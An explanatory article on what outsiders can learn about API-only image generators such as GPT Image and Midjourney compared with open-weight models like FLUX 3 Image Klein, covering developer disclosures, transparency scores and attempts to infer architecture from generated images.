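# Closed-weight and open-weight image generators: what can be evaluated when a model is available only through an API

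## How an image generator works and what outsiders can reach

An image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Some developers publish their generators' weights, the billions of numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with a suitable graphics card can download and run the model. These are called open-weight models. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model only through a programming interface (an API), an app or a website. These are usually called API-only models, and they include OpenAI's GPT Image series and Midjourney, although most people use Midjourney through a website.

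The distinction matters when someone tries to check a result. Suppose two researchers send the same prompt, "a nurse reading a map at a bus stop", to the same API-only model. One gets a photograph of a woman in the rain, and the other gets a watercolour of a man. Some difference is expected because generators start from random numbers, but the researchers can't tell whether that explains all of it. The developer may have changed the model between the two requests, one account may have features the other lacks, or a hidden language model may have rewritten the prompt differently each time. With an open-weight model, they could compare files and settings to find the cause.

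### From prompt to picture

Users of a commercial generator interact with a service, which includes everything between their prompt and the returned image. The service typically has six parts, though developers merge or skip some of them.

The prompt first reaches an input filter, which blocks requests the developer does not want to serve. Users can sometimes tell when the filter has blocked a prompt. On Youchuan, a Chinese platform that distributes Midjourney's models, a prompt with sensitive words produces error 403, according to Alibaba Cloud's *开放接口* ("Open Interface").

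The service next rewrites the prompt, expanding, trimming or replacing the user's words before the image model receives them. Some companies make this step visible. Ideogram lists "Magic Prompt" among the options in its *Image Settings*, and Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models, advertises "prompt upsampling" in its API in *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026). Midjourney V8.1 appears to shorten long prompts. Unofficial user notes titled *v8.1... 😍😍* describe tests in which a "Long Prompt" warning appeared while the interface kept displaying the original text. Those notes are weak evidence about the mechanism, but outsiders have little other evidence.

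OpenAI added a heavier version of this step in April 2026 with ChatGPT Images 2.0, which has a thinking mode that searches the web and plans the layout before drawing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* (2026). OpenAI reserved the mode for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers, according to heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web*, so a free user and a paying user can enter the same prompt and have it processed differently. Web search results can also change from week to week, which could change the picture even if the model stays the same.

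The text encoder then converts the final wording into lists of numbers that guide the image generation. The encoder is often a language model itself, and developers don't always include its parameters in the model's stated size. For example, the 5.6 billion parameters that Black Forest Labs gives for FLUX 3 Image Klein cover only the generator.

The generator usually produces a compressed representation of the picture, which the image decoder expands into pixels. Compression saves a lot of computing. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains about 3.1 million numbers, while a common design compresses it to a grid of 128 by 128 positions with 16 numbers at each, or about 262,000.

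Last, an output filter inspects the finished image and may withhold it. Many services also process the image at this point, which can mislead testers. The FLUX API, for example, includes "pixel restoration", which keeps the unedited regions of a picture unchanged. Anyone who uses that API to measure how well FLUX 3 Image Klein preserves a background during editing is measuring the model and the restoration step together.

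### Diffusion and autoregressive generation

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Many recent systems use a variant called flow matching, which mixes a compressed training image x₀ with random noise ε of the same size: x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, where t runs from 0 (all image) to 1 (all noise). The network receives the mixture, t and the encoded caption, and learns to predict ε − x₀, the direction from image to noise. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise at t = 1 and moves against the predicted direction in small steps until t = 0. The seed, a whole number, fixes the starting noise, so the same model with the same settings and seed gives the same or nearly the same image. The base version of FLUX 3 Image Klein takes 50 steps. Black Forest Labs also publishes a "distilled" version, trained to generate images in fewer steps, which takes 16.

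An autoregressive model generates an image the way a chatbot generates text, one token at a time. A separate network first learns to represent images as sequences of tokens, each standing for an entry in a fixed list of visual codes. The probability of a whole image z₁, …, z_n is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, p(z_i | z₁, …, z_{i−1}, prompt). The generator draws each token at random according to these probabilities, and each draw affects the probabilities of the tokens after it. A seed, where the developer offers one, fixes the draws. OpenAI describes its GPT Image models as autoregressive, whereas DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 were diffusion models. Developers can also combine the methods, for instance by having an autoregressive model produce a rough plan that a diffusion model turns into pixels, so a model described as autoregressive may also use diffusion.

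### What a tester can learn from the two ends

Written as a formula, the whole service is a chain of functions, each applied to the result of the one inside it:

image = O(D(G(E(R(I(prompt))), seed)))

I is the input filter, R the prompt rewriting, E the text encoder, G the generator, D the image decoder, and O the output filter with any post-processing. The formula is a simplification, because some designs use one network for both E and G. R is often a language model with its own randomness, so fixing the seed of G does not make the service's output repeatable.

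A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Here the input is the prompt and the output is the image, and all six functions lie between them. White-box access lets a tester inspect and alter the weights and the internal computations.

A hidden property of the service is identifiable if no other value of that property would produce the same available observations. Many interesting properties are not identifiable. For example, if a service's pictures all look like softly lit photographs, R may be adding "photograph, soft light" to every prompt, or R may add nothing and the developer may have trained G on softly lit photographs. If these two designs return the same images for every prompt, sending more prompts will not show which one the service uses.

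A tester cannot work out the text encoder's internal numbers from images alone, however many they collect. Suppose E′ encodes the text as E does and then applies a reversible scrambling h, and G′ undoes h before doing what G does. Then G′(E′(x), seed) = G(E(x), seed) for every text x and every seed, so the two systems produce identical images from different internal numbers.

How well a tester can tell a system's components apart depends on the access the service gives. Error 403 from Youchuan shows that a filter rejected the prompt. If a service lets users turn rewriting off, a tester can separate the effects of R and G by comparing images made with and without it, which no number of ordinary prompts would allow.

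### Levels of access

Several closed services let users set the seed, which is the most useful control they offer. Adobe documents one for its Firefly API in *Understanding Firefly API Seeds*, and Ideogram has a seed setting in its web app. Midjourney accepts any whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295. According to Midjourney's help page *Seeds*, images from the same seed are "99% identical" in V8.1, but the company doesn't say how it measured that. It also warns users not to expect the same results across sessions. A researcher can therefore use a Midjourney seed to compare two prompts within a session, but should not count on it to check a result from an earlier one.

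| What a tester can do | Downloaded weights | API | Website only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the seed | Yes | On some services, such as Adobe's | On some, such as Midjourney and Ideogram |
| Switch off filters | Yes, if they are separate programs; refusals or gaps trained into the weights remain | Only as far as the developer offers a setting | Rarely |
| Read internal activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs) | Yes | No | No |
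| Fine-tune (continue training on new images) | Yes, on the tester's own hardware | Only if the developer sells it, and the result stays on the developer's servers | No |
| Keep a copy | Yes; the Black Forest Labs generator takes 11.2 GB at 16-bit precision | No, only the images | No, only the images |

It can also be unclear which model a tester of a closed service is using. Midjourney lets users choose a version, but some of its features run on a different one. Its help page *Version* lists V6.1 as the model behind the editor for both V7 and V8.1 images. Omni-reference, a feature that carries a person or object over from another picture, works on V8 jobs only because V7 renders them, as Crosley (2026) noted in *Midjourney V8 Prompting*. In these cases, G is not the model named in the version label.

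The default model version can also change. Midjourney announced in June 2026 that it had switched its default from V7 to V8.1. Crosley dates that change to June 10 and the switch to V8.2 to July 24. A tester who never changed the version setting would have used three models in under seven weeks. Developers also withdraw models. OpenAI planned to withdraw DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 on May 12, 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*.

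### Does Midjourney have an API?

For years Midjourney had no public API. When Midjourney v6 was current, the testing firm Artificial Analysis made an exception to include it in a public ranking of mostly API-accessible models. *Image Generators in the Arena* recounts that the firm had to estimate a price, $66 per thousand images, from Midjourney's policies. Two similar rankings accepted only open models and so left out both Midjourney and DALL-E.

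Midjourney still had no official API in October 2026, according to Staniul's survey of the alternatives, *8 Best Midjourney APIs & Their Cost (Working in 2026)*, published on a software vendor's blog. Unofficial APIs typically operate a customer's own account remotely, and the customer risks losing it. The version of Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026) that took effect on May 27, 2026 prohibits automated tools, allows one account per user, and forbids reverse engineering of the service or the images it makes. The company reserves the right to change its algorithms and asks customers not to "create any dependencies on any attributes of the Services". Read literally, these terms rule out a scripted benchmark of a thousand prompts. They may also rule out much forensic work on the images, depending on how broadly a court would interpret "reverse engineer".

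Outsiders can reach Midjourney indirectly through China. The reseller Atlas Cloud offers Midjourney V8.2 through an API, and its *Youchuan V8.2 Text-to-Image* describes Youchuan as Midjourney's officially authorised platform in that country, run by a Shanghai company. Atlas Cloud has a commercial interest in saying so, but Alibaba Cloud's *悠船开放接口参考* ("Youchuan Open Interface Reference") gives the description some support, because its parameters apply to versions v6, v6.1, v7, v8 and niji 6, which are Midjourney's own names. The interface returns four images and the seed for each request, along with an "audits" field that has one entry per image and may record an output check.

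So a tester can apparently automate Midjourney's model through a different service. Atlas Cloud caps prompts at 1,024 characters, while Alibaba Cloud gives a limit of 8,192 for Youchuan's own interface. In the formula, G may well be the same as on midjourney.com, but outsiders can't assume that I, R and O are, so a refusal rate measured on Youchuan may not apply to midjourney.com.

### The main models in late 2026

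OpenAI's current API-only model is GPT Image 2.6, released on November 4, 2026. Its predecessor came out in September and included two API models, Sunburst and Flare. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), OpenAI put its output at more than 3 billion images a week across ChatGPT and the API. Outsiders had to infer from OpenAI's wording which of the two models was stronger. The developer Willison (2026), in his own *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, concluded that it was probably Sunburst, because a sentence in OpenAI's guide recommended that model for precise editing.

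Midjourney V8.2 and Google's Nano Banana line are the other prominent closed-weight generators. Nano Banana 2 is Google's nickname for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, as Neowin explained in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*.

Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3 Image Klein, a small open-weight model, on October 15, 2026. Other open-weight models include Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, Krea 2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Labs-Image. Black Forest Labs lists Qwen-Image-2.1 at 7 billion parameters and Krea 2 at 12.9 billion. It also reports that Klein beat two closed models, Ideogram V4.5 and its own FLUX.2 [pro], in internal evaluations. The comparison left out GPT Image, Midjourney and Nano Banana, so it doesn't show that open-weight models have caught up with the best closed ones.

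### Open weights, open data and open licences

A model can be open in three ways, which people often conflate by calling all of these models "open source". Open weights means anyone can download the parameters. Open training data means outsiders can also find out which images and captions the developer used, and ideally obtain them. An open licence permits anyone to use, modify and redistribute the model for any purpose.

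A model can have downloadable weights, public training data or a permissive licence without having the others. The first Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, had downloadable weights and was trained on images from LAION, a public index of links to pictures on the web, but its licence prohibited a list of uses. Alibaba released the original Qwen-Image in 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard open licence, without publishing the training set. For FLUX 3 Image Klein, Black Forest Labs wrote its own licence, the FLUX Kommunity License, and its announcement describes the training material only in general terms, as images for spatial detail, video for motion and audio for information about events.

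Researchers who download the weights may therefore still not know where a model's tendencies came from. Two researchers who both report results for "FLUX 3 Image Klein" may also have run different files. The model comes in base and distilled versions, with several builds that store the weights at lower precision to save memory, and the builds can produce slightly different pictures from the same seed. Because the researchers have the files, they can compare them to find out whether they ran the same one.

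## What developers' own documents say

People who test an API-only model have no files to compare, so they usually start with what the developer has published. That may be a research paper, a launch post or a system card, which is a report released with a model and mostly about safety. Since 2025, European law has added a standard form about training data.

Even developers known for secrecy have disclosed some details about their models. OpenAI named several of DALL-E 3's components in a paper, although the paper was not meant to describe how the model was built. Midjourney has disclosed almost nothing about its models' design, but it has published a rough outline of their training data.

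### DALL-E 3's components

*Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues, 2023) is OpenAI's main technical account of DALL-E 3. The researchers warn in the introduction that it "does not cover training or implementation details of the DALL-E 3 model". The paper focuses on captions. The text that accompanies images on the web often leaves out the background or the number of objects, and some of it is advertising. The researchers suspected that models trained on such text learn to ignore parts of a prompt, so they built a program that writes captions, applied it to their training images, and tested whether models trained on the new captions followed prompts better.

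To test synthetic captions, OpenAI trained several research models separate from DALL-E 3. Each was trained for 500,000 steps with 2,048 images per step, or about a billion images in all. One model was trained only on the original captions. Two others were trained on 95% synthetic captions, short ones in one case and long ones in the other. OpenAI compared the models by CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well an image matches a text. Both synthetic-caption models scored slightly higher than the first on original captions and much higher on long synthetic ones. OpenAI then trained DALL-E 3 on 95% synthetic captions and 5% original ones.

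The paper covers the research models and DALL-E 3 in different places, and it is easy to attribute a detail to the wrong one.

| | Research models | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | T5 XXL | T5, size not stated |
| Generator | Three-stage diffusion model | "Scaled-up version" of the research model, size not stated |
| Compressed representation | From a public autoencoder, 32 by 32 positions | From the same autoencoder, grid size not stated |
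| Image decoder | Apparently the autoencoder's own | A diffusion decoder that OpenAI trained, with two steps |
| Training image size | 256 by 256 pixels | Not stated |
| Synthetic captions | None to 95%, depending on the experiment | 95% |

An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one that compresses images and one that restores them. OpenAI took its autoencoder from Rombach and colleagues, whose work also led to Stable Diffusion. For DALL-E 3, it then trained its own image decoder, a small diffusion model that consistency distillation reduced to two steps. Betker and colleagues report that the new decoder clearly improved fine details such as faces and lettering. The appendix on the research models is confusingly titled "Image decoder", though it describes what most people would call the generator.

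The researchers mention the text encoder only briefly, while discussing DALL-E 3's spelling mistakes. The encoder is T5, a public language model from Google. It receives text as tokens that often stand for whole words, so the image model has to infer the spelling, and the researchers suspect that this explains the missing and extra characters. They don't say which size of T5 DALL-E 3 used, though T5 XXL is a reasonable guess, given that DALL-E 3 is a larger version of the research model.

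In a footnote, Betker and colleagues write that DALL-E 3 has many improvements over DALL-E 2, that the paper omits many of them, and that the team lacked the time and computing power to test each one separately. They ask readers not to attribute the scores to synthetic captions alone. The research models do provide evidence that better captions help, because they differed only in their captions. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of DALL-E 3's lead on tests such as DrawBench came from captions and how much from changes the paper omits.

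The researchers also published the instruction they gave GPT-4 for expanding short captions into descriptions of 15 to 80 words. Developers rarely disclose how they rewrite prompts, though the researchers don't say whether ChatGPT used the same instruction for its customers. The paper doesn't give DALL-E 3's parameter count or the number or source of its training images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) adds only that the images and captions came from "a combination of publicly available and licensed sources".

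### OpenAI's later image models

In March 2025, OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT with the image generator in GPT-4o, its main chat model at the time. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) states that the new generator is autoregressive, whereas DALL-E used diffusion, and that it is part of GPT-4o's own architecture. The addendum doesn't give the number of tokens per image or explain how tokens become pixels.

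OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), contains a hint about that last step. Its first example is a picture of a woman writing on a whiteboard, and the prompt specifies what she writes. Her text includes a proposal to "compose autoregressive prior with a powerful decoder" and a diagram in which tokens pass through a transformer and then a diffusion stage to become pixels. This would be the combined design described earlier. Whoever wrote the prompt clearly knew the subject and may have been describing the real system, but it is a demonstration prompt, and OpenAI never presents it as a specification.

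The diagram also doesn't fit well with OpenAI's earlier *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which describes GPT-4o as a single network that processes all inputs and outputs, including images. Read literally, that description rules out a separate diffusion stage. OpenAI may have been speaking loosely, since a network could produce all the image tokens and still rely on another program to draw them. The documents alone don't establish whether GPT-4o uses a separate diffusion stage.

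OpenAI disclosed less about design in 2026. The Next Web reported that when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Images 2.0 that April, it called the model "GPT for images" and declined to say whether it was autoregressive, diffusion-based or a hybrid. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) has no section on architecture or training data. The "autoregressive" label therefore comes from what OpenAI said about its 2025 model. It may well apply to the later models, but OpenAI has not confirmed this in these documents.

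OpenAI's next card, the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, lists three kinds of data source: public information from the internet, information from partner companies, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. OpenAI also says that it filters out some personal information and harmful content. The passage begins "Like OpenAI's other models", and little in it is specific to images. It doesn't disclose how many pictures OpenAI used, which partners supplied them, or whether most of the captions were still synthetic. According to OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, the card for Images 2.6, the current model, covers capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance.

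These cards give far more detail about the filters around the generator than about the generator itself. For Images 2.0, OpenAI describes a check on the request before it reaches the image system, a second check on the text and images that go in, and a third on the finished picture. In the notation used earlier, the company has described I and O in some detail but disclosed almost nothing about E, G and D.

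### Midjourney's score in the Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have tried to measure this kind of openness. The third edition of their index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its distribution and use. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while Midjourney and xAI tied for last with 14 each.

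Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index. Midjourney did not, so the index team wrote one from public information, with an AI agent helping to search. This probably lowered Midjourney's score somewhat, since Wan and colleagues found that companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, partly because they can disclose new facts in them. The title of the resulting document, *Midjourney Transparency Report*, is a little misleading because the report comes from CRFM, the Stanford research centre that hosts the index.

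Stanford CRFM assessed Midjourney V7 and gave it zero on all of the first 59 indicators. These include how the company acquired its data, how much data it used, how much computing power training took, how large the model is and what its components are. Midjourney also received no points for risk evaluations or for saying whether its training data overlapped with any test data. Stanford CRFM was strict about partial disclosures. Midjourney had announced that V7's fast mode took 22 seconds instead of 36, but it received no point for this because it had not specified the task or the computing power involved. It also received no point for a press release that named Google Cloud as its provider, because it was unclear whether Google was still the only one.

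Two of Midjourney's 14 points are weak evidence of openness, because they came from the same lack of access that makes its models hard to evaluate. It received one for disclosing its distribution channels, because it had no public API and did not release weights. It received the other for quantization (the numerical precision at which customers get the model), because the question did not apply to a company with no public API or released weights. Other points were better earned, including those for its change log, its published terms and its plans for future models.

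The index can't be used to rank Midjourney against the other large image services. It assessed OpenAI on the language model o3, Google on Gemini 2.5, and Alibaba, which scored 26, on the language model Qwen 3 (Stanford CRFM, 2025). GPT Image, Nano Banana and Alibaba's image generator therefore have no scores.

That score of 26 also shows that releasing weights doesn't guarantee disclosure about anything else. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored the five companies with open-weight models higher on average than the eight with closed ones. But IBM and AI21 Labs account for much of the lead. Those two averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, which is below the average for all 13 companies.

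### Disclosure rules in the EU and California

Midjourney disclosed more in 2026, in a form that follows European rules. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission, whose guidelines count large text-to-image models as general-purpose, published a template for the summary in July 2025. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, while models already on the market have until August 2, 2027. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement by the Commission, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

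The template is a compromise between copyright holders, who want to know whether a developer used their work, and developers, who want to protect trade secrets. It has sections for general information, data sources and data processing. Developers give the amount of data in broad ranges and don't list individual works, but they must name large public datasets and the main websites they crawled. Most companies must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content taken. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

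California's Assembly Bill 2013, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. It covers systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. The summary must include much of what the European form covers, such as sources, approximate size, licensing and synthetic data. It must also state whether the datasets include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, which the European form does not directly require. The law sets no penalty of its own.

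Neither law requires a developer to publish the dataset, so researchers who read a summary can't check it against the data. The Commission can demand more information than the public sees.

### Midjourney's training summary, line by line

Midjourney's Public Summary of Training Content (2026) covers its "Image and Video family of models".

| Subject | Midjourney's answer | What stays unsaid |
|---|---|---|
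| Text | Less than 1 billion tokens | Whether this includes every caption |
| Images | More than 1 billion | How many more |
| Video | More than 1 million hours | How many more |
| Public datasets | Yes, for text and images | The name of any dataset |
| Licensed data | Yes, for text and images | The licensors |
| Other private datasets | Yes, for text and images, under confidentiality agreements | The sellers and the contents |
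| Web crawling | Yes, for text, images and video, from 2023 to the present | The crawlers' names and the websites |
| User data | Yes, from users' interactions with the models | How much, and from which users |
| Synthetic data | Yes, for text and images | Which internal models made it, and the share |
| Other sources | Datasets acquired "through its business operations" | What these are |

The summary is an advance on the 2025 index report, which recorded no information about how Midjourney acquired its data. Midjourney now says that it crawls the web, buys data, and trains on its customers' prompts. These admissions are fairly credible because the company has little to gain by inventing them. Under the index's rules, the summary might have earned the point for acquisition methods, but not the one for data size, which requires a figure to one significant digit.

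Midjourney ticked the video box under web crawling but left it blank under public datasets, licensed data, other private datasets, user data and synthetic data. If the form is accurate, Midjourney's million or more hours of video came from crawling or from the unexplained "business operations".

Midjourney's figures of more than a billion images and less than a billion tokens of text would mean less than one token per image on average, and a token is usually a word or part of one. Nobody could train a model to follow detailed prompts on captions that short. The most likely explanation is that Midjourney counted most captions as part of its image data, where it mentions "textual metadata associated with images". Midjourney doesn't confirm this in the form, however, and the text figure is of little use unless readers know what it includes.

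Some answers don't provide the information requested. Where the template calls for the names of crawlers, Midjourney wrote "Deals are bound by confidentiality obligations", which suggests that other companies did at least some of the crawling. A site owner can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away, but excluding only Midjourney's crawlers requires knowing their names. For the most relevant domain names, Midjourney listed ".com, .org, and .net as well as other global sites". Hundreds of millions of addresses share those endings, so a photographer could not use them to find out whether Midjourney had crawled a particular site.

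The form is also inconsistent about opt-outs. Midjourney first says its public datasets exclude sources that opted out through tools such as robots.txt, and that its crawlers are designed to respect such instructions. Later it says it honoured them "where appropriate", without explaining when doing so would not be appropriate. It also states that it has not signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which includes commitments on opt-outs.

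The document's dates are also hard to reconcile with the models it lists. Midjourney labels it "Version #1" and gives March 17, 2026 as both its last update and the models' release date in the EU, yet it lists V8, V8.1 and V8.2. According to VidMuse's *Midjourney 8.2*, a guide on a software vendor's blog, V8.2 was released as a preview on June 25 and became the default on July 24. Crosley gives the same July date. Midjourney may have edited the document later without changing the date, or it may have already planned all three versions in March. Editing seems more likely, since it would be unusual to declare a model's training data three months before its preview.

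It is unclear which statements in Midjourney's summary apply to V8.2. Midjourney says that it used datasets "as late as March 2026" and that it trains the model continuously. If someone added V8.2 to an existing summary without updating the rest, the March cutoff may describe only V8. Researchers who cite the summary should save a dated copy, because later edits might not be visible.

### Checking a document against a model

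Open-weight models need documentation too, but users can check some of it. For example, the generator in FLUX 3 Image Klein has 5.6 billion parameters, so at two bytes each, the file should be about 11.2 gigabytes. Anyone who downloads the file can check its size and count the parameters directly. If the company had described the wrong architecture, people would have found out when they tried to load the weights.

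The weights file does not list the images used to train the model. Midjourney's form is in places more informative about training data than Black Forest Labs' general description, since it gives size bands and separates crawled from purchased data. The open-weight model is much easier to verify as software, but readers have to trust the developer's account of where the images came from, much as they do with Midjourney's.

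How far outsiders can check a developer's statement about an API-only model depends on whether it has consequences they can see in the model's output. Betker and colleagues write that DALL-E 3 is unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of", and they attribute this to the same weakness in their captioning program. Anyone with access could have tested the claim of unreliability by requesting a hundred pictures of a cat to the left of a dog. A high failure rate would be consistent with the explanation but would not confirm it, because a weak text encoder might produce the same mistakes.

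The 95% figure for synthetic captions is even harder to check from outside. When the researchers trained models on 80%, 90% and 95% synthetic captions, the CLIP scores rose with the share but differed by less than a point. The researchers could see that difference because they had kept everything else the same. An outsider could not infer the share of synthetic captions from DALL-E 3's pictures, because many other choices also affect the score.

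Outside researchers can only partly check OpenAI's tests for gender bias. The company used prompts that left gender open, such as "a doctor", and reports that 79% of the individuals pictured by 4o image generation were male, down from 86% for DALL-E 3. A researcher could run a similar test through the API, but a result of 65% wouldn't show that OpenAI had misreported its figure. The researcher might have chosen different occupations or classified faces differently, or OpenAI might have changed the service since. To check the published figure, the researcher would need OpenAI's full set of prompts, its classifier and the same version of the service.

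A truthful document may still not describe the service people use today. OpenAI notes in the Images 2.5 card that its safety results apply to a fixed set of prompts and to the model and safeguards it tested. Statements about design call for the same caution, though developers rarely say so. A system card is good evidence of what a developer was willing to say about a named model on a given date, and concern for its reputation gives the developer some reason to be accurate. A researcher can safely write that OpenAI described 4o image generation as autoregressive in March 2025, but would need a newer statement from OpenAI or evidence from the images themselves to write that GPT Image 2.6 is autoregressive.

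## Inferring the architecture from the images

When OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025, it called the model autoregressive but didn't explain how the model's tokens become pixels. Yan, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried to infer this from the generated images in *GPT-ImgEval*, and concluded in early April that GPT-4o probably uses a diffusion model to produce the final image. Researchers could apply the same method to any closed generator, so its weaknesses matter beyond GPT-4o.

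### Training a classifier on two known designs

Yan and colleagues considered three designs but tested only the two they saw as the main contenders. In one, an autoregressive transformer produces tokens and a diffusion model turns them into pixels. In the other, visual autoregressive modelling (VAR), a transformer first predicts the whole image at very low resolution, then adds detail at higher and higher resolutions. VAR seemed plausible because ChatGPT showed users a blurry picture that gradually sharpened, although a web designer could add that animation to any kind of model.

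The researchers generated 10,000 images with a VAR generator and 10,000 with a diffusion-based one, so they knew which architecture had produced each image. They then trained a binary classifier to tell the two sets apart. Both generators had received the same prompts, from a benchmark of short requests such as "a photo of a banana", so the classifier couldn't rely on differences in subject matter.

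Finally, Yan and colleagues ran the classifier on images from GPT-4o. OpenAI didn't yet offer an API for generating these images, so the team had collected them with scripts that operated the ChatGPT website and opened a new window for each prompt. They report that the classifier "consistently" labelled the images as diffusion-based, and they call this strong evidence. They don't say what percentage received that label, or how accurately the classifier sorted new images from the two known generators.

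### An unlisted third design

A classifier with two outputs must choose one of them even when neither is correct, and it can strongly favour the one it chooses. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier trained on four open-weight generators. It identified the source of every test image from those four, but when given 10,000 real photographs, it assigned an average of 89% of the probability to one of the generators, FLUX.2-dev.

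An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter for GPT-4o. Suppose the classifier has a 95% chance of labelling nearly all of GPT-4o's images as diffusion-based if GPT-4o has a diffusion decoder, and a 5% chance if it uses VAR. Someone who considers only these two designs, and thinks them equally likely at first, should be 95% confident in diffusion after seeing that result: 0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95.

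In a third possible design, a transformer predicts ordinary image tokens, a decoder without diffusion turns them into a small picture, and another program enlarges it. The enlargement might leave smooth textures that resemble the diffusion examples more than the VAR ones. Suppose this design has a 90% chance of producing the same result.

| Design | Probability before the test | Chance of the result | Product | Probability after the test |
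|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion decoder | 40% | 95% | 0.380 | 66% |
| VAR | 40% | 5% | 0.020 | 3% |
| Ordinary tokens, then enlargement | 20% | 90% | 0.180 | 31% |

Confidence in diffusion is now 66% instead of 95%. With these numbers, the test nearly rules out VAR but barely distinguishes the other two designs. The odds of diffusion against the third design were 2 to 1 before the test and are about 2.1 to 1 after it. Collecting more images from GPT-4o wouldn't help much, because nobody has measured how the classifier responds to the third design.

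### Traces of upscaling and colour

Yan and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o enlarges its pictures. When they gave it a blurry image and asked for no changes, it returned a sharp one. They also thought the images might contain watermark-like features. The service could be upscaling or watermarking images in post-processing, and the classifier could have relied on traces of that rather than on traces of the decoder.

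Their figures for upscaling are inconsistent. They tested seven programs that detect AI-generated images, including NPR, which looks for traces of enlargement. In the text, they write that NPR reached 99% accuracy on GPT-4o samples and take this as support for upscaling. Their table lists its accuracy as 78.25%, lower than that of three other detectors.

Both figures could be right if the 99% counts only GPT-4o's images and the 78.25% also counts the real photographs in the test. If the test had equal numbers of each, NPR would have wrongly flagged about 42% of the real photographs, which would make its 99% much less impressive. The researchers don't explain the difference, so neither figure is good evidence for upscaling.

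The GPT-ImgEval classifier might also have learned to use colour. Peng and colleagues shrank images from their four open-weight models to 2 by 2 pixels and trained a new classifier on them, which identified the source model 85% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Images that small contain no fine decoder traces, so this classifier must have used broad differences in colour and brightness. GPT-4o's images tended towards yellow and orange at the time. If the diffusion generator in the GPT-ImgEval experiment also made warmer pictures than the VAR generator, the classifier there could have labelled GPT-4o's images by their colour.

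A better experiment would use several generators of each type and test the classifier on generators that were not in its training data. It would also include upscaled images and allow the answer "neither". Open-weight models make this possible because their designs are known. If the classifier could sort unfamiliar diffusion and VAR models correctly, its result for GPT-4o would be much stronger evidence.

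### Does a poor copy reveal the tokenizer?

GPT-ImgEval contains a separate argument about GPT-4o's image tokenizer, the network that converts pictures into tokens. A discrete tokenizer rounds each part of the image to the nearest entry in a fixed list of codes, while a continuous tokenizer keeps the unrounded numbers.

Yan and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o altered lighting, colours and faces even when they asked it to return a picture unchanged. They wrote that discrete tokenizers are known for strong and stable reconstruction, and inferred that GPT-4o probably uses a continuous one. They also cited other researchers' finding that discrete tokens can impair a model's understanding of images.

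Lin, Geng and colleagues (2025) report measurements in *VTBench* that undermine the reconstruction argument. They took the tokenizers out of open-weight models, passed images through them and compared the copies with the originals. One of their measures was PSNR, which is higher for a closer copy. On 100 large images, the continuous tokenizer from FLUX.1-dev scored 41.5 dB and Infinity-d64, a discrete one, scored 37.6 dB. GPT-4o scored 15.4 dB when they asked it to recreate the same images, although it had generated them itself.

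Every 10 decibels corresponds to a tenfold change in squared error, so GPT-4o's copies had more than 100 times the squared error of the copies made by either tokenizer. Continuous tokenizers generally made better copies than discrete ones in these tests, so a poor copy isn't evidence for a continuous tokenizer. The gap is so large that the tokenizer probably wasn't the main problem, and GPT-4o may instead draw a new picture using the original as a guide.

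### VTBench's rival hypothesis

Lin and colleagues made a different guess about how GPT-4o produces its pixels. They gave it pictures of research abstracts whose text was too blurred for people to read, and asked for an exact copy. Three other image editors reproduced the blur, while GPT-4o returned clean, readable sentences. When separately asked to read the blurred text, GPT-4o gave an answer that closely matched the words in the redrawn picture. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o interprets an image through language before drawing it. They argued that this pointed to an autoregressive model, since diffusion models tend to copy illegible text as it is.

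The researchers probably go too far in calling the restored text a hallucination. Their reason is that the blurred pictures contained no readable characters, but one text that GPT-4o extracted matches the abstract of a paper on BitNet, a small language model, almost word for word. GPT-4o could not have memorised the abstracts, because the researchers chose ones published on April 16, 2025, too late for that. Enough of the letters must have survived the blurring for GPT-4o to work out most of the wording.

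The experiment suggests that a language model is involved, but a diffusion model could still have drawn the result. If a language model reads the blurred page and passes on the words, a diffusion model can draw them clearly. The three editors used for comparison may have copied the blur because they lacked such a language model, not because they used diffusion.

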